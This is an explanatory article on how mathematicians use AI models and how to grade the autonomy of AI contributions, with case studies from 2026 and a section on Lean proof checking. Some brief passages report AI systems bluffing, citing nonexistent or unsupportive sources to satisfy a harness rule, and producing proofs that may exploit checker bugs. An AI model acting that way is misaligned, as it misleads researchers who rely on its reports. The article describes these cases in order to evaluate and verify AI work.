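# How mathematicians use AI models, and how autonomous AI contributions to mathematics are

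## How a mathematical result is produced, checked and graded for autonomy

AI-assisted mathematics is mathematical research in which an artificial intelligence (AI) program does part of the work. Mathematicians have used computers in proofs for decades. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map by reducing the problem to a finite list of cases and having a computer work through them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have changed how the work is divided between people and machines. In July 2025 two of these models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that by November 2026 people working with models had disproved the Jacobian conjecture and announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,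 released in a form that a computer can check.

"AI proved this theorem" can describe very different events. A mathematician might work on a problem for months and ask a chatbot for a single missing inequality, or a company might run a model on thousands of problems, with nobody looking at a proof until the model has finished it. Autonomy is the share of the mathematical work that the model did without human mathematical input, and it can differ between stages of the research. It is separate from significance, which is how much the result matters to mathematicians in its field. A model can prove a trivial result entirely alone, or supply one lemma to an important theorem.

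### Stages of research

Liu, a Stanford mathematician who helps build AI systems for proving theorems, divides research into a loop of six stages. The first is discovery, which includes choosing a problem worth the effort, noticing a pattern and proposing a conjecture to explain it. The second is problem solving, which ends in a proof, a counterexample or a computed answer, and the third is verification, in which someone checks that answer. In the fourth stage, understanding, mathematicians work out why the proof holds, which of its ideas is new and how it connects with other results. The last two stages are communicating the work through papers, talks and teaching, and applying it elsewhere.

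Liu's systems target problem solving and verification, the two stages that nearly all the news about AI and mathematics concerns. Verification matters more than an outsider might expect, because only a handful of people may be able to judge a proposed solution to a given research problem, and peer review in mathematics often takes more than a year. A model can help by rereading a proof for errors. A proof checker can remove most of the need for trust, but it has drawbacks, which the section on Lean below explains.

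Discovering mathematics is harder to delegate to AI than solving problems that humans pose. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) treat AI problem-solving as already normal and ask whether AI could find worthwhile mathematics by itself. They list ten criteria for an agent that does, including proposing new theorems and definitions, selecting a few as interesting, justifying the selection, and continuing to make discoveries when its own output becomes its starting knowledge. A system that only proves the statements it is given does none of these things, however hard the statements are.

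Understanding a proof is also hard to delegate because, although a model can write an explanation, this stage is complete only when people understand it. "Digestion" is a convenient name for the human work of understanding, simplifying and explaining a proof, and relating it to other mathematics, after a person or a model has found it.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Formally, it is a function *p*<sub>θ</sub> from finite token sequences to probability distributions over the vocabulary, where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. To write a proof, the program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Each distribution depends only on θ and the context, which is the text given to the model at that step.

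An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as search, code and a proof checker. The harness is everything in the agent except the model: prompts, tools, memory and the coordination of several model instances. To find a paper, for example, the model writes a search request in an agreed format. The harness detects the request, runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model then continues.

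Many mathematical agents work in a loop of generating and verifying. In Rethlas, one of the agents in Liu's notes, one model instance writes a candidate proof as a chain of lemmas. Another instance, which has not seen the reasoning behind the proof, lists errors and gaps, and the loop stops only when that list is empty. Google DeepMind's Aletheia adds a third role that revises the proof. Its builders, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), found in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that a model often recognises a flaw it had overlooked when the checking is separate from the original reasoning. They guess that training may reward bluffing, or that a long train of thought may give misleading support to its own conclusion.

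The harness can determine whether a model solves a problem. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups, while Rethlas, a harness running GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes from the problem statement alone. This is one of three such comparisons, all on problems that the harness's builders selected, so it doesn't show how often the harness matters. The harness also makes it harder to judge whether a result is autonomous, because Rethlas includes written advice like a thesis supervisor's, such as to try toy examples first and to look for counterexamples. People wrote that advice before anyone gave the agent the problem, so it differs from a hint about the problem itself.

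### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Users write definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean, and a small trusted program called the kernel verifies every step. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in this form is called formalization. Users can build on Mathlib, a community-maintained library that covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate mathematics.

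People and models usually write tactics, short commands that search for a piece of the argument, instead of writing out the elementary steps. Each tactic produces a proof term, which is a complete record of the steps, and the kernel checks that term. According to Lean's reference manual, a faulty tactic can therefore waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

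Every proof rests on axioms, and mathematics in Lean ordinarily uses three. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, one allows a choice of element from any non-empty collection, and one governs the construction that treats related objects as the same. Users can add more, but a single false axiom can make every statement provable. Lean's *Axioms* chapter demonstrates this by declaring a false statement as an axiom and deriving 2 = 5 in one line. People write the placeholder `sorry` where a step is still missing, and Lean treats it as an axiom that proves anything. The editor flags a `sorry` in the theorem itself but can show a theorem as proved when the `sorry` is in a lemma it depends on. The Lean manual therefore recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other lemmas.

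These steps protect against honest mistakes. The manual has a separate category for "malicious" proofs, meaning code designed to mislead, and it includes AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed. For these it recommends a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in one file, and the party claiming a proof supplies the proof in another. According to Lean's *Comparator* page, the tool builds the second file in isolation from the rest of the computer, confirms that the statement and every definition it relies on match the trusted file, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

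The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about a simple rule on whole numbers. He had made it with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. The developers traced the bug to the kernel's handling of one kind of data type, according to their account, which the forum user skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a false statement, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The trick worked even under Comparator, according to the release note from Lean (2026). An independently written checker, nanoda, did not share the bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Agreement among many checkers gives better protection, and Lean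 now hosts a public comparison that runs more than ten of them on common test cases. An ordinary proof is very unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, but the episode is a reason to recheck important proofs with several up-to-date checkers.

A much more common problem is one that no kernel can detect. Suppose someone wants to formalize the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function *f* on the interval from 0 to 1 attains a maximum at some point *x*, so that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in the interval. The following Lean code looks right at a glance.

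```lean
theorem has_maximum (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc 0 1)) :
    ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc (0:ℝ) 1, ∃ x ∈ Set.Icc (0:ℝ) 1, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

The quantifiers are in the wrong order. As written, the theorem is that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), which the last line proves by taking *x* = *y*. Lean correctly accepts the proof because the statement is true, but the statement does not imply that *f* has a maximum. One clue to the mistake is that the proof never uses `hf`, the assumption of continuity. Putting the quantifiers in the right order but leaving out continuity would make the statement false. For example, the function that equals *x* below 1 and 0 at 1 has no maximum.

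Statement fidelity is whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language. A check in Lean guarantees only the formal statement. In an example from Lean's documentation, a challenge leaves a blank and asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the tool accepts the proof. In September 2026, a dispute arose over statement fidelity in a much larger proof, OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

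*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalizes whole research papers. Four experts in mathematical optimization compared its Lean statements with 20 source papers and judged 473 of 494 (95.7%) faithful. All 21 unfaithful statements were in code that Lean accepted and that had no placeholders left. An error rate near 4% is tolerable in a library that people keep revising, but less so when only the main theorem matters.

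Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, tried to automate the comparison. Their method generates test statements from the English theorem, then uses Lean to check which of them follow from the formal version and which imply it. On 2,183 pairs of English and formal statements with known errors, it caught 89.6% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. Using a language model to classify the pairs caught 63.3% of the unfaithful ones. The method has a weakness in that it defines two statements as the same if Lean can prove them equivalent, and any two true theorems meet that definition because each follows from the axioms alone. Presumably the 30-second limit on each proof search is what separates them in practice. An important theorem still needs an expert to read the statement and its definitions.

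### A scale with two axes

A correct proof of a faithful statement may still be a minor exercise, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is. Feng and colleagues call this an evaluation gap and blame it for a wave of exaggerated claims. Companies have a motive to overstate what their models did, and mathematicians now have one too, because a paper that credits AI attracts more attention. In February 2026, after consulting eleven mathematicians who were not co-authors, Feng and colleagues proposed a grading scheme. They based it on the car industry's levels for self-driving, but gave it two axes.

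The first axis has three classes of autonomy. In class H (primarily human), people produce the core mathematics and AI helps with searches, calculations or routine proofs that they could have done themselves. In class C (collaboration), both contribute something essential. In class A (essentially autonomous), the AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention. A result stays in class H if a conversation with a model only leads a mathematician to a key idea, even if the research would not have happened without it.

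The second axis measures a result's significance, regardless of how it was produced. The table lists the five levels and shows where Feng and colleagues placed their own results.

| Level of significance | H: primarily human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty: fit for an olympiad or a doctoral exercise | – | – | Erdős problems 652, 654, 935 and 1040 |
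| 1, minor novelty: new, but short of a research paper | – | – | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2, publication grade: publishable in a sound research journal | Arithmetic volumes; bounds for robust decision processes | Independence polynomials; generalization of Erdős 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3, major advance: published in one of the top five general journals | – | – | – |
| 4, landmark breakthrough: once in a generation, as with Fermat's Last Theorem | – | – | – |

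The Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, and eigenweights are constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. Levels 3 and 4 were empty in every class. Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result, from anyone, that had come close to level 3. That changed in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances in the plane. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal.

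The grades are modest, even though the researchers were grading their own work. They assigned level 0 to solutions of problems that had been open for decades, because the solutions were elementary and the problems had stayed open through obscurity. The classification of problem 935 is doubtful, because the paper counts it among the autonomous solutions but elsewhere lists it as a rediscovery of a result already in the literature. A result's significance level can drop when someone finds an older paper that contains it.

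Feng and colleagues deliberately made Level 2 broad to avoid ranking human papers against one another, and it covers most of what professional mathematicians publish. They warn the public not to take a grade of A2 as a sign that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. They also insist that only experts in the field can assign a level, so the scheme describes the evaluation gap but does not close it.

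To document who did what, they propose a Human-AI Interaction Card, a short table that lists the exchanges in order. The card for the eigenweights paper has three questions from a human, one for each of three families of groups, and three fully correct solutions from Aletheia. For any result in class C or A, they suggest publishing at least the raw prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas, as they did for the three papers that have cards. People wrote the final text of every paper in the project, on the principle that an author must answer for the contents and only a human can.

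### Grading the workflow

Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, instead grade how the researcher works. At level 0, "Classical", the researcher uses no AI. At level 1, the AI is a "Consultant", a chatbot that answers specific questions. At level 2, it is a "Typist" that produces text or code but does not run anything. At level 3, it is a "Collaborator" that carries out whole tasks on the researcher's computer, and the researcher reviews each one before assigning the next. At level 4, it is a "Research Associate" that follows a research plan for hours or days, repeatedly making and evaluating its own attempts, while the researcher occasionally checks in and corrects its course.

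This scale helps someone decide how to set up a project, but it is a poor guide to who had the ideas. An agent can run at level 4 for a weekend and return only routine calculations, which would make the resulting theorem class H. A person can also paste an open problem into an ordinary chatbot and receive a full proof. Zimmer and colleagues assign that tool to level 1, where they describe the researcher as doing the core intellectual work, but Feng and colleagues would put the proof in class A. One advantage of the workflow scale is that Zimmer and colleagues explicitly allow a different level for each task within a project.

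### Autonomy stage by stage

The main objection to any single grade of autonomy is that it averages over stages that may have nothing in common, as the two papers in class C2 show. For the paper on independence polynomials, which concern arrangements of particles in which no two are adjacent, Aletheia supplied the strategy for the harder theorem and the mathematicians worked out a rigorous proof. For the generalization of Erdős 1051, Aletheia solved the original problem, another model proposed one extension with only heuristic support, and people took the theorem further and proved it. Both papers get the letter C, which does not show who supplied the ideas and who supplied the rigour.

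Humans chose the questions for every Class A result, and for the Erdős problems they also corrected minor inaccuracies in the solutions. "Essentially autonomous" therefore describes only the problem-solving stage, not the whole research process.

Evidence from neighbouring fields also suggests that autonomy is better described task by task than as one level for a whole workflow. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents a language model for mathematics, reaches this conclusion after rating how independently AI worked on each task in the project. The ratings ranged from 2 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific work, charts autonomy against stages of research but classifies each system by the highest level it reached. This makes systems easy to sort but overstates the autonomy of any system with only one strong stage. Each of the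 five levels in *AutoResearch AI* (2026) combines who controls the workflow, who executes the tasks and who validates the results, so a project in which an agent plans and executes everything while people check every line has no obvious level.

Defenders of a single autonomy grade can answer that it was meant to measure only autonomy. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues for one framework with six levels of autonomy, but wants autonomy reported separately from capability, reliability, scientific significance and other properties. King notes that a system at a middle level may make an important discovery, while one at the top may produce trivial or wrong work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, similarly treats a benchmark score and a claim to have solved an open problem as different kinds of achievement rather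 than levels on one scale. Its criteria for any claimed result are whether the statement is faithful, whether the result is new and how the proof was produced.

The answer is correct but incomplete. It keeps readers from mistaking a high autonomy grade for praise of the mathematics, a distinction Feng and colleagues had already made by grading the two on separate axes. But it doesn't distinguish the two C2 papers, which have the same grades for autonomy and significance and differ in who did which part. Only a stage-by-stage account captures that difference. Such an account replaces one disputed judgement with half a dozen, and Feng and colleagues kept their classes coarse to avoid disputes. Their interaction cards record much of the detail that these classes leave out.

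The cards have no place for failures, and they omit the attempt count, which is the number of problems or runs that people tried, including those that came to nothing. Reliability, on King's list, means how often a system errs and how badly, and nobody can work that out from successes alone. A card listing three questions and three correct answers would look the same whether the agent had succeeded on everything it tried or on one problem in a hundred. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in their text that the eigenweights paper grew out of a wider set of research problems, and that the models made no autonomous progress on most of them.

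## Mathematicians using models on their own research problems

Mathematicians who give a model a problem from their own research usually know the related literature, have some idea of what an answer should look like, and can steer the model or let it work on its own. Their use ranges from chatting with a model for a few minutes to running an agent for days.

### Everyday uses

Most of these uses are small tasks. In *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), the MIT mathematician Etingof lists them for students: finding references, explaining a difficult step in a book, computing examples, suggesting questions, attempting proofs and proofreading. Etingof's main rule is to keep up with the mathematics in anything one discusses with AI. Etingof writes that anyone who uses a model's argument in a paper should check every step, rewrite it in their own way and be able to explain it on the spot.

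To search the literature, a researcher states a question precisely and asks the model what is known about it. The answer needs checking because models cite nonexistent papers, misreport real ones, and may guess a paywalled article's contents from its abstract. Liu gives an example of a faulty citation from the algebraic groups problem that Rethlas solved in 44 minutes. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and the harness requires the agent to quote every outside result in full. The agent avoided quoting the book by citing a free survey, but the theorem it cited does not contain the assertion the proof needed.

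Testing examples has changed more. Andrew Sutherland, who wrote parts of Etingof's guide, notes that finding concrete cases of an abstract question, then writing and running the code for them, could once have been a research project in itself. Etingof's explanation is that researchers constantly skip illuminating calculations because they take too long, and a model makes many of them worth doing.

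Models also help with lemmas outside a researcher's own field. In *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, machine-learning theorists describe using an earlier generation of agents to write a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of months. They supplied proof sketches and the agents filled in the details, correctly about three-quarters of the time. The theorists found the agents most reliable on arguments that are standard in some field of mathematics, which is useful because the researcher often does not know that field.

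Etingof recommends giving a model's proof to a second model before reading it, to avoid wasting hours on a proof that is plausible but broken. The researcher tells the second model that they are sceptical, then passes its objections back to the first model until the first model withdraws the proof or the two agree. Only then does the researcher read the proof. Agreement is weak evidence that the proof is correct, because models share training data and make similar errors. For writing, Etingof suggests asking a model to comment on about ten pages at a time and telling it not to rewrite them. One reason is that a model can reproduce someone else's text without attribution, and the person who pastes it in is responsible for the plagiarism.

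Liu estimated in November 2026 what each kind of tool costs. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are general-purpose coding agents. The quota is the weekly usage limit of a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

| Tool | Suitable problem | Typical time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | discussion, small questions, literature | minutes |
| Codex or Claude Code | one that the user expects to be solvable | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
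| Rethlas | one whose solution may have a simple logical structure | 1 to 5 hours |
| Danus or Pharos | a complicated one that needs many lemmas | about one weekly quota per 12 hours |

Liu, who helped build the last three, warns that the figures vary widely with the problem and the model. OSVerify, a separate checking agent, reviews a finished paper in one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of the quota.

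In May, Etingof still considered models much better at imitating known arguments than at original mathematics, and expected the guide to go out of date quickly. Most of the cases below are from July or later.

### A counterexample in five hours

A matroid is an abstract record of which subsets of a finite collection are independent, in the way that vectors can be linearly independent. In 2016 Ben Elias, Nicholas Proudfoot and Max Wakefield defined a polynomial for every matroid, called its Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. They conjectured that its coefficients are log-concave, meaning that the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours. Based on experimental evidence, Katie Gedeon, Proudfoot and Benjamin Young made the stronger conjecture in *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids* (2016) that all the polynomial's zeros are real and negative.

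One of the two conjectures implies the other. If all the zeros are real, the coefficients are log-concave. If the coefficients are also positive, they are unimodal, meaning they rise to a peak and then fall. A polynomial whose coefficients fall and then rise again therefore refutes both conjectures, but non-real zeros alone refute only the stronger one.

On 13 July 2026, Cheng and Liu gave Rethlas the stronger conjecture (*Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal*, 2026). In the prompt, they defined the polynomial and asked Rethlas to prove or disprove that all its zeros lie on the negative real axis, without mentioning log-concavity. Rethlas used GPT-5.6 Sol as its base model and ran for 4 hours and 59 minutes. The same model failed to finish a solution in two prompts when used through its web interface at its strongest setting.

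In Rethlas's generate-and-verify loop, the generator keeps its notes between rounds, including a record of failed approaches so that it does not repeat them. The verifier starts fresh each round. The harness also blocks literature search every other round, so the agent alternates between working alone and reading.

Four approaches failed. In the most useful failure, a known formula gave polynomials with non-real zeros, but the agent showed that no matroid had the properties the formula assumed. It then turned to matroids formed by deleting points from a finite geometry, all of which are certain to exist.

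The final example starts with the 127 nonzero vectors of length seven whose entries are 0 or 1, added modulo 2. The agent deleted 13 of them, namely the seven nonzero vectors of a three-dimensional subspace and six others. It proved that for this matroid the coefficient of *t*<sup>*j*</sup> is the number of *j*-dimensional subspaces whose nonzero vectors all belong to the deleted set. There is one such subspace of dimension zero, and there are 13 of dimension one, seven of dimension two and one of dimension three. The polynomial is therefore

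1 + 13*t* + 7*t*² + *t*³.

Its discriminant is −268, and a real cubic with a negative discriminant has two non-real zeros. The verifier had rejected an earlier version of the proof because one lemma relied on an unstated hypothesis, that the remaining vectors span the whole space. The generator added the hypothesis and checked it for the example, and the verifier then accepted the proof.

This polynomial does not refute the weaker conjecture, because its coefficients are log-concave (13² exceeds 1 × 7, and 7² exceeds 13 × 1). Cheng and Liu refuted the weaker conjecture by working out why the example succeeds. They proved that the coefficients count deleted subspaces over any finite field, provided that the deleted set is small, meaning that in the original space and in each relevant quotient of it, every subspace made up of deleted points has less than half the full dimension.

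With this theorem they could design a polynomial to order. In a space of dimension 17 over the field with two elements, they deleted a six-dimensional subspace, which contributes 63 points, and 589 further points placed so that they create no new deleted subspaces of dimension two or more. The extra points raise only the coefficient of *t*, from 63 to 652:

1 + 652*t* + 651*t*² + 1395*t*³ + 651*t*⁴ + 63*t*⁵ + *t*⁶.

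The coefficients fall from 652 to 651, then rise to 1395, so they are not unimodal, and both conjectures are false. Cheng and Liu also found a geometric proof of the theorem, in which the condition on the deleted set becomes a standard condition on a map between two algebraic varieties. They thank the mathematician Matt Larson for comments that substantially improved the results.

Cheng and Liu chose the problem and are the paper's only authors. They credit Rethlas with the first counterexample, and they published the prompt, the agent's proof and a summary of the failed approaches. They also note that one of the agent's lemmas was already in the literature.

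Liu concludes from the case that understanding still needs human experts, since the agent did not generalize its construction, explain it geometrically or connect it with the second conjecture. But the prompt asked only whether one statement was true, and the loop stops once the verifier accepts an answer, so Rethlas may be able to do more than this run shows. By October, *Real-rootedness of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of sparse paving matroids* (2026) had cited the counterexample and taken up the original question for one restricted class of matroids.

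### A shared graph of verified facts

Rethlas pursues one hypothesis at a time and writes its proof in a single document, which two agents cannot safely edit at once. Its successor Danus, from July 2026, replaces the document with a graph. Each node is a fact (a statement with a proof that a verifier has accepted), and each arrow shows that one fact depends on another. Several workers can add facts in parallel. A worker that needs an earlier result usually loads only its statement, which keeps the context short. If a fact turns out to be false, the system removes it and everything that depends on it.

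Danus enforces the division of labour by limiting which tools each agent can call. The main agent plans and assigns tasks but cannot submit facts. Workers submit facts, and only a verifier, started afresh for each submission, can accept them into the graph. The run succeeds when the original problem statement is accepted as a fact. The verifier is the weak point because other workers will build on any false statement it accepts, and Liu reports that it occasionally accepts one.

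In May 2026 Ronnie Cheng had just finished a paper constructing algebraic objects called tangent classes for matroids. He delayed posting it so that Liu's group could test their agents on the problem while the answer was still impossible to look up. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress. Three Rethlas runs produced drafts, but the verifier rejected them all. Danus solved the problem in about five days, accumulating 3,157 facts, and the proof needed 499 of them.

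Pharos, released in September, adapts this design to stronger models. Its workers spend an hour or two on each fact, compared with about ten minutes for Danus's workers. Its main agent keeps a "route board" listing every approach, how far each has got and what to try next. It tries the known techniques first and uses their failures to propose new ones.

### The Miyaoka–Mori criterion

The best-documented Pharos run produced a new proof of a 1986 theorem by Yoichi Miyaoka and Shigefumi Mori about curves in a smooth projective variety *X*, which is a smooth shape defined by polynomial equations. The anticanonical degree of a curve *C* in *X* is an integer that roughly measures how positively *X* curves along *C*. Miyaoka and Mori proved that if this degree is positive, every point of *C* lies on a rational curve, meaning one that a line can parametrize.

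The earlier proof famously moves the problem to number systems in which adding 1 to itself *p* times gives 0, uses an operation that exists only there to raise the degree, and then transfers the rational curves back to the original setting. *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (Guo and Xie, 2026) gives a proof that avoids moving to these number systems. Guo and Xie state that Pharos found this proof.

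Bin Guo and Song-Yan Xie had been looking for a direct proof. They had tried GPT-6 Astra Pro in its web interface with a colleague, but many rounds of mathematical guidance had not produced one. They then asked the Pharos team to submit the problem together with archives of their failed attempts, so that Pharos could avoid those approaches. About 19 hours into the run, they read a progress report, saw the approaches that the archives were meant to rule out, and suggested stopping. The team continued because Pharos still had a route that it rated as promising, and Pharos found a proof an hour later. Everyone learned only afterwards that the archives had never reached Pharos, so the run had been autonomous by accident.

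The proof uses jets, which are Taylor expansions cut off after some order *k*. Let *d* be the anticanonical degree of *C*, *n* the dimension of *X*, *a* the degree of *C* in the surrounding projective space, and δ the largest degree among the equations that define *X*. The argument chooses *k* so that

*d* (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) > 2(*n* + 1)δ*a*,

which is always possible because the sum in brackets grows without limit. It then finds a family of jets along a curve covering *C* that satisfy the equations of *X* up to order *k*. The inequality forces all their coefficients of order *k*/δ or higher to vanish, so what remains is a polynomial of degree below *k*/δ. Substituting it into any equation of *X* gives a polynomial of degree below *k*. That polynomial has no terms up to order *k*, because the jet satisfies the equations that far, so it is zero. The truncated expansion therefore traces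 a real curve inside *X*, and a further step obtains a rational curve through each point of *C*.

The run took 19 hours and 57 minutes and used just under twice the weekly limit of a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription. Pharos explored seven routes, which it divided into 30 sub-routes, and established 273 facts. The final proof uses four of them. The Pharos team, who wrote the appendix on the run, argue that the other 269 guided the search. The log gives this some support, because Pharos started the sub-route that led to the proof only in the last two hours, after tests on special cases.

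The team then ran Pharos again with the experts' advice included, and it reached essentially the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes. None of the directions the experts suggested appears in that proof. Within the first hour, Pharos found counterexamples showing where each direction was blocked, which exposed the real obstacle sooner. This could plausibly explain the eight hours saved, but models sample their output at random, so one run of each kind is not enough to tell how much of the difference came from the advice.

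Guo and Xie checked the argument, rewrote and expanded it, and take responsibility for the main text. A second system of agents formalized the central argument in Lean within a week, for almost $50,000 in metered model use. The search cost much less, but the two prices are not directly comparable because it ran on a flat-rate subscription, within about two weeks' allowance. Much of the formalization work went into definitions that Mathlib lacks. Stating the main theorem correctly took about 15,600 lines of Lean, not counting any proof, so even checking that the Lean statement matches the theorem is a substantial job. Guo and Xie thank Wanyi He for a careful check of the formalization.

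The theorem was already known. The new mathematics is the method and a more precise version of the theorem that bounds the degree of the rational curves. Autonomy was high at the problem-solving stage, but the work's significance depends on what geometers do with the method.

### Asking for a framework

Henry Bosch asked Pharos for a more general result, whereas nobody had asked Rethlas to generalize its matroid example. Bosch had proved a bound for stationary geodesic networks, which are networks of straight segments whose pulls balance at every junction. A. Shelley had some related lower bounds for these networks and for a model of colliding point particles. They wanted to combine the two problems and optimize the constructions.

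According to Liu, Pharos failed at first to improve the construction. Once it was given Bosch's paper and Shelley's new lower bound, it took about an hour to improve Bosch's bound from faster than exponential to exponential. Bosch then suggested that both problems might belong to a common framework. Given this suggestion as a prompt, Pharos took between half an hour and an hour to write a manuscript that unified the two problems under one definition, using Hamiltonian mechanics, a standard formulation of the laws of motion. Claude Fable 5.1 had failed at the same task without a harness.

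Pharos was next asked to optimize the bounds. It raised the lower bound on the base of the exponential from 2<sup>1/3</sup> to 3<sup>1/4</sup> (about 1.26 to 1.32), after slightly relaxing the problem, and cut the upper bound from 8 to 3.98. Shelley and Bosch spent several days simplifying the proof with Claude before posting it. A human came up with the name "collision systems".

The agent proposed a definition that unifies two subjects, which is closer to theory-building than anything in the matroid or Miyaoka–Mori runs. But Bosch conjectured that such a definition existed, which is itself a discovery and probably the harder part to automate. Saying that the agent "created the framework" would leave out Bosch's contribution.

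### Banach spaces: problems from people and from a pipeline

The cases so far each concern a single problem. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, instead used a program to search preprints for open questions in Banach space theory, the study of complete vector spaces with a notion of length. The program selected questions that looked narrow enough to attack, and agents attempted them with minimal guidance. They used ordinary tools, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Codex agents working on a folder of files. Acuaviva and Acuaviva chose this field because somebody had to be able to check the answers.

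Acuaviva and Acuaviva report that "many" of the claimed full solutions survived that check, more than they had expected. They therefore added five harder problems chosen by people. The specialists Tomasz Kania and Kevin Beanland each proposed two, and Antonio Acuaviva proposed one. The model generated proofs for all five without a mathematician supplying lemmas along the way, although it could return to a problem and build on its earlier attempts. Acuaviva and Acuaviva then verified, corrected and edited the proofs, and published the original outputs. They did not formalize the results.

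One of Kania's problems concerns vectors of length 1 in an infinite-dimensional space. A classical theorem guarantees an infinite sequence of them whose mutual distances are all at least 1 + ε, for some fixed ε > 0. A natural complex version treats *x* and θ*x* as the same point when |θ| = 1, and measures the distance between *x* and *y* as the smallest value of ‖*x* − θ*y*‖ over all such θ. Mathematicians knew how to keep all these distances above 1, but the excess might shrink towards zero along the sequence. The model proved that every infinite-dimensional complex normed space has an infinite sequence of such vectors whose distances, measured this way, are all at least 1 + ε for some fixed ε > 0.

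Acuaviva and Acuaviva think several of the five results could have been separate papers. They also chose which outputs to promote, so the five proofs do not imply a 100% success rate. Checking the proofs took real work, as the section on the fifth problem runs to about 50 pages.

### A spanning tree algorithm

In a paper of 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did even less of the problem-solving themselves. The paper gives an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. Its running time is proportional to the number *m* of possible links, which is the best possible because any algorithm must read every link.

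Computer scientists had come close decades earlier. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved linear time with an algorithm that makes random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle removed the randomness, but his algorithm's running time has an extra factor, the inverse Ackermann function, which is below 5 for any network that could exist in practice. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran then found an algorithm that is provably as fast as any that works by comparing costs, but they could not determine its running time. The new result settles a theoretical question and is unlikely to make a noticeable difference to users of real networks.

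Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra), with "minimal human intellectual intervention". According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The argument would be class A on Feng and colleagues' scale, with people left to check and digest it. Khanna, Putterman and Song are still the paper's authors in the usual way, and readers know how the work was divided only because the three disclosed it.

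In a blog post of 25 November, Aaronson wrote that such use of AI had become standard. He is well placed to observe theoretical computer science, but his impression does not measure how many mathematicians work this way. Before the end of the month, other researchers had cited the result in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a neighbouring problem. The paper comes with Lean files for its own results and an acknowledgement that two models helped with the writing.

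## Erdős problems solved by students, amateurs and professionals with public models

In late 2025, people without a research post also began to produce new mathematics with commercial models. Most of them worked on Erdős problems. Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters before his death in 1996, often with a cash prize, and they range from minor curiosities to central problems of number theory and combinatorics. Newcomers could find them easily because the mathematician Thomas Bloom had started to collect them on a website in 2023.

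Bloom built the site for personal use and had ChatGPT write the code, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In August 2025 he added comment threads, and strangers began to check one another's arguments there. That November Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted progress he had made on a problem without using AI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, thought it had a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him that it didn't. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

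### Who took part and how they worked

Van Doorn had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics. Kevin Barreto is an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. Nat Sothanaphan, the most prolific commenter on the site, is a software engineer. Most of these people are semi-experts who have enough training to follow many of the arguments but do not work in research. Price, who has less training, told Quanta Magazine that he cannot verify the solutions he gets from models, and Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

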